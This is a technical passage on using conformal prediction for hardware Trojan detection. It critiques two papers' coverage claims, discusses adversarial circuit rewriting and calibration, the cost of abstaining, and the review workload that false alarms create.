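Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2023), in *Risk-Aware and Explainable Framework for Ensuring Guaranteed Coverage*, applied this method to Trojan detection. Their classifier was logistic regression on features of the RTL code, not a GNN, and it had three classes: clean, infected and "evolving Trojan". A generative network produced the examples in the third class as lists of numbers that imitate the features of known Trojans. Nothing ensures that these examples correspond to working circuits.

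| α | Sets without the correct label | Average number of labels in a set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 20.4% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.50 |

The error rate follows α closely, as the theory predicts when the calibration and test examples come from the same dataset. When a set is empty, the network abstains and the system passes the circuit to a human. At α = 0.1, the sets contained 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6% of them were empty.

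Vishwakarma and Rezaei sometimes claim more than the guarantee supports. One circuit had p-values of 0.114 for clean, 0.053 for infected and 0.119 for evolving Trojan, so at α = 0.05 its prediction set contained all three labels. They nevertheless describe the circuit as an evolving Trojan with a 95% detection guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the full set, which could not have been wrong because it included every possible label.

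### When someone rewrites the circuits

The coverage guarantee assumes that test circuits resemble the calibration circuits, and deliberate rewriting violates that. An attacker can search for a version of a Trojan that looks highly unusual for an infected circuit and ordinary for a clean one. The prediction set then contains only "clean", and the detector makes a confident error. If every infected circuit were chosen this way, coverage for that class could fall to zero.

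Rewriting can do harm even when overall coverage stays at 95%, because the guarantee is an average over circuits. If one in 20 infected circuits has been rewritten, a detector could miss all the rewritten ones and still meet its target for infected circuits.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the distribution of circuits between calibration and use. It weights each calibration circuit x by q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the probabilities of x in use and in calibration. Vishwakarma and Rezaei claim that their guarantee holds under such a change, but their formula has no weights. Even with weights, the method would require q, which an attacker would not reveal, and the weights are undefined for circuits that could not have appeared in calibration.

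A stricter variant keeps a label if any permitted rewrite of the circuit would have kept it:

include k if the maximum of p_k(C″) over all C″ in E_B(C′) exceeds α

Here C′ is the circuit that the detector receives, and E_B(C′) is the set of equivalent circuits within budget B. If C′ is a rewrite of C and the budget allows the reverse change, C is in this set. The correct label is therefore included whenever it would have been included for C, so coverage stays at least 1 − α. But computing the maximum presents the same difficulty as computing a certificate. A search that misses the rewrite with the highest score may drop the correct label, and a loose upper bound may keep nearly every label.

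A more practical option is to calibrate on rewritten circuits. If an engineer resynthesises every calibration circuit with the tools likely to produce the test circuits, the two groups will resemble each other again. The engineer could also run an attack on every calibration circuit, which would restore coverage against that attack but not against a stronger one.

### The cost of abstaining

Suppose a model's answer is correct with probability p, an error costs c_e and a manual review costs c_r. Abstaining is cheaper when

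(1 − p) c_e > c_r.

If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the model should answer only when its answer is at least 99.9% likely to be correct. This rule requires reliable probabilities. Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Deep Learning*, trained detectors on two representations of each circuit, a graph and a table of features, and combined the detectors using conformal p-values. The combined detector ranked a random infected circuit above a random clean one 92.8% of the time.

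Vishwakarma and Rezaei acknowledge that their model is not well calibrated, and they attribute this to the imbalance between clean and infected circuits. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.159 for the combined detector and 0.180 for the graph alone. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.25. If a fifth of the circuits were infected, one that always answered 20% would score 0.16, almost the same as the combined detector.

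The workload also grows with the size of a design. Whitten and colleagues report 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates for one Trojan detector, or 474 in a design with 100,000 gates. If a network also abstained on 5% of the gates, an engineer would have another 5,000 to examine. Changing the synthesis tool could make far more gates look unfamiliar to the network, even without an attacker.

Formal checking can do some of this work if there is a reference design. When a piracy detector abstains, an equivalence checker can compare the suspect circuit with the original, although a match would not prove copying. The checker can also compare an unlabelled module with known adders and multipliers if someone has identified the module's boundaries and matched its inputs and outputs. A buyer looking for Trojans in another company's design often has no clean version to compare it with, so most of those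 circuits would need manual review.
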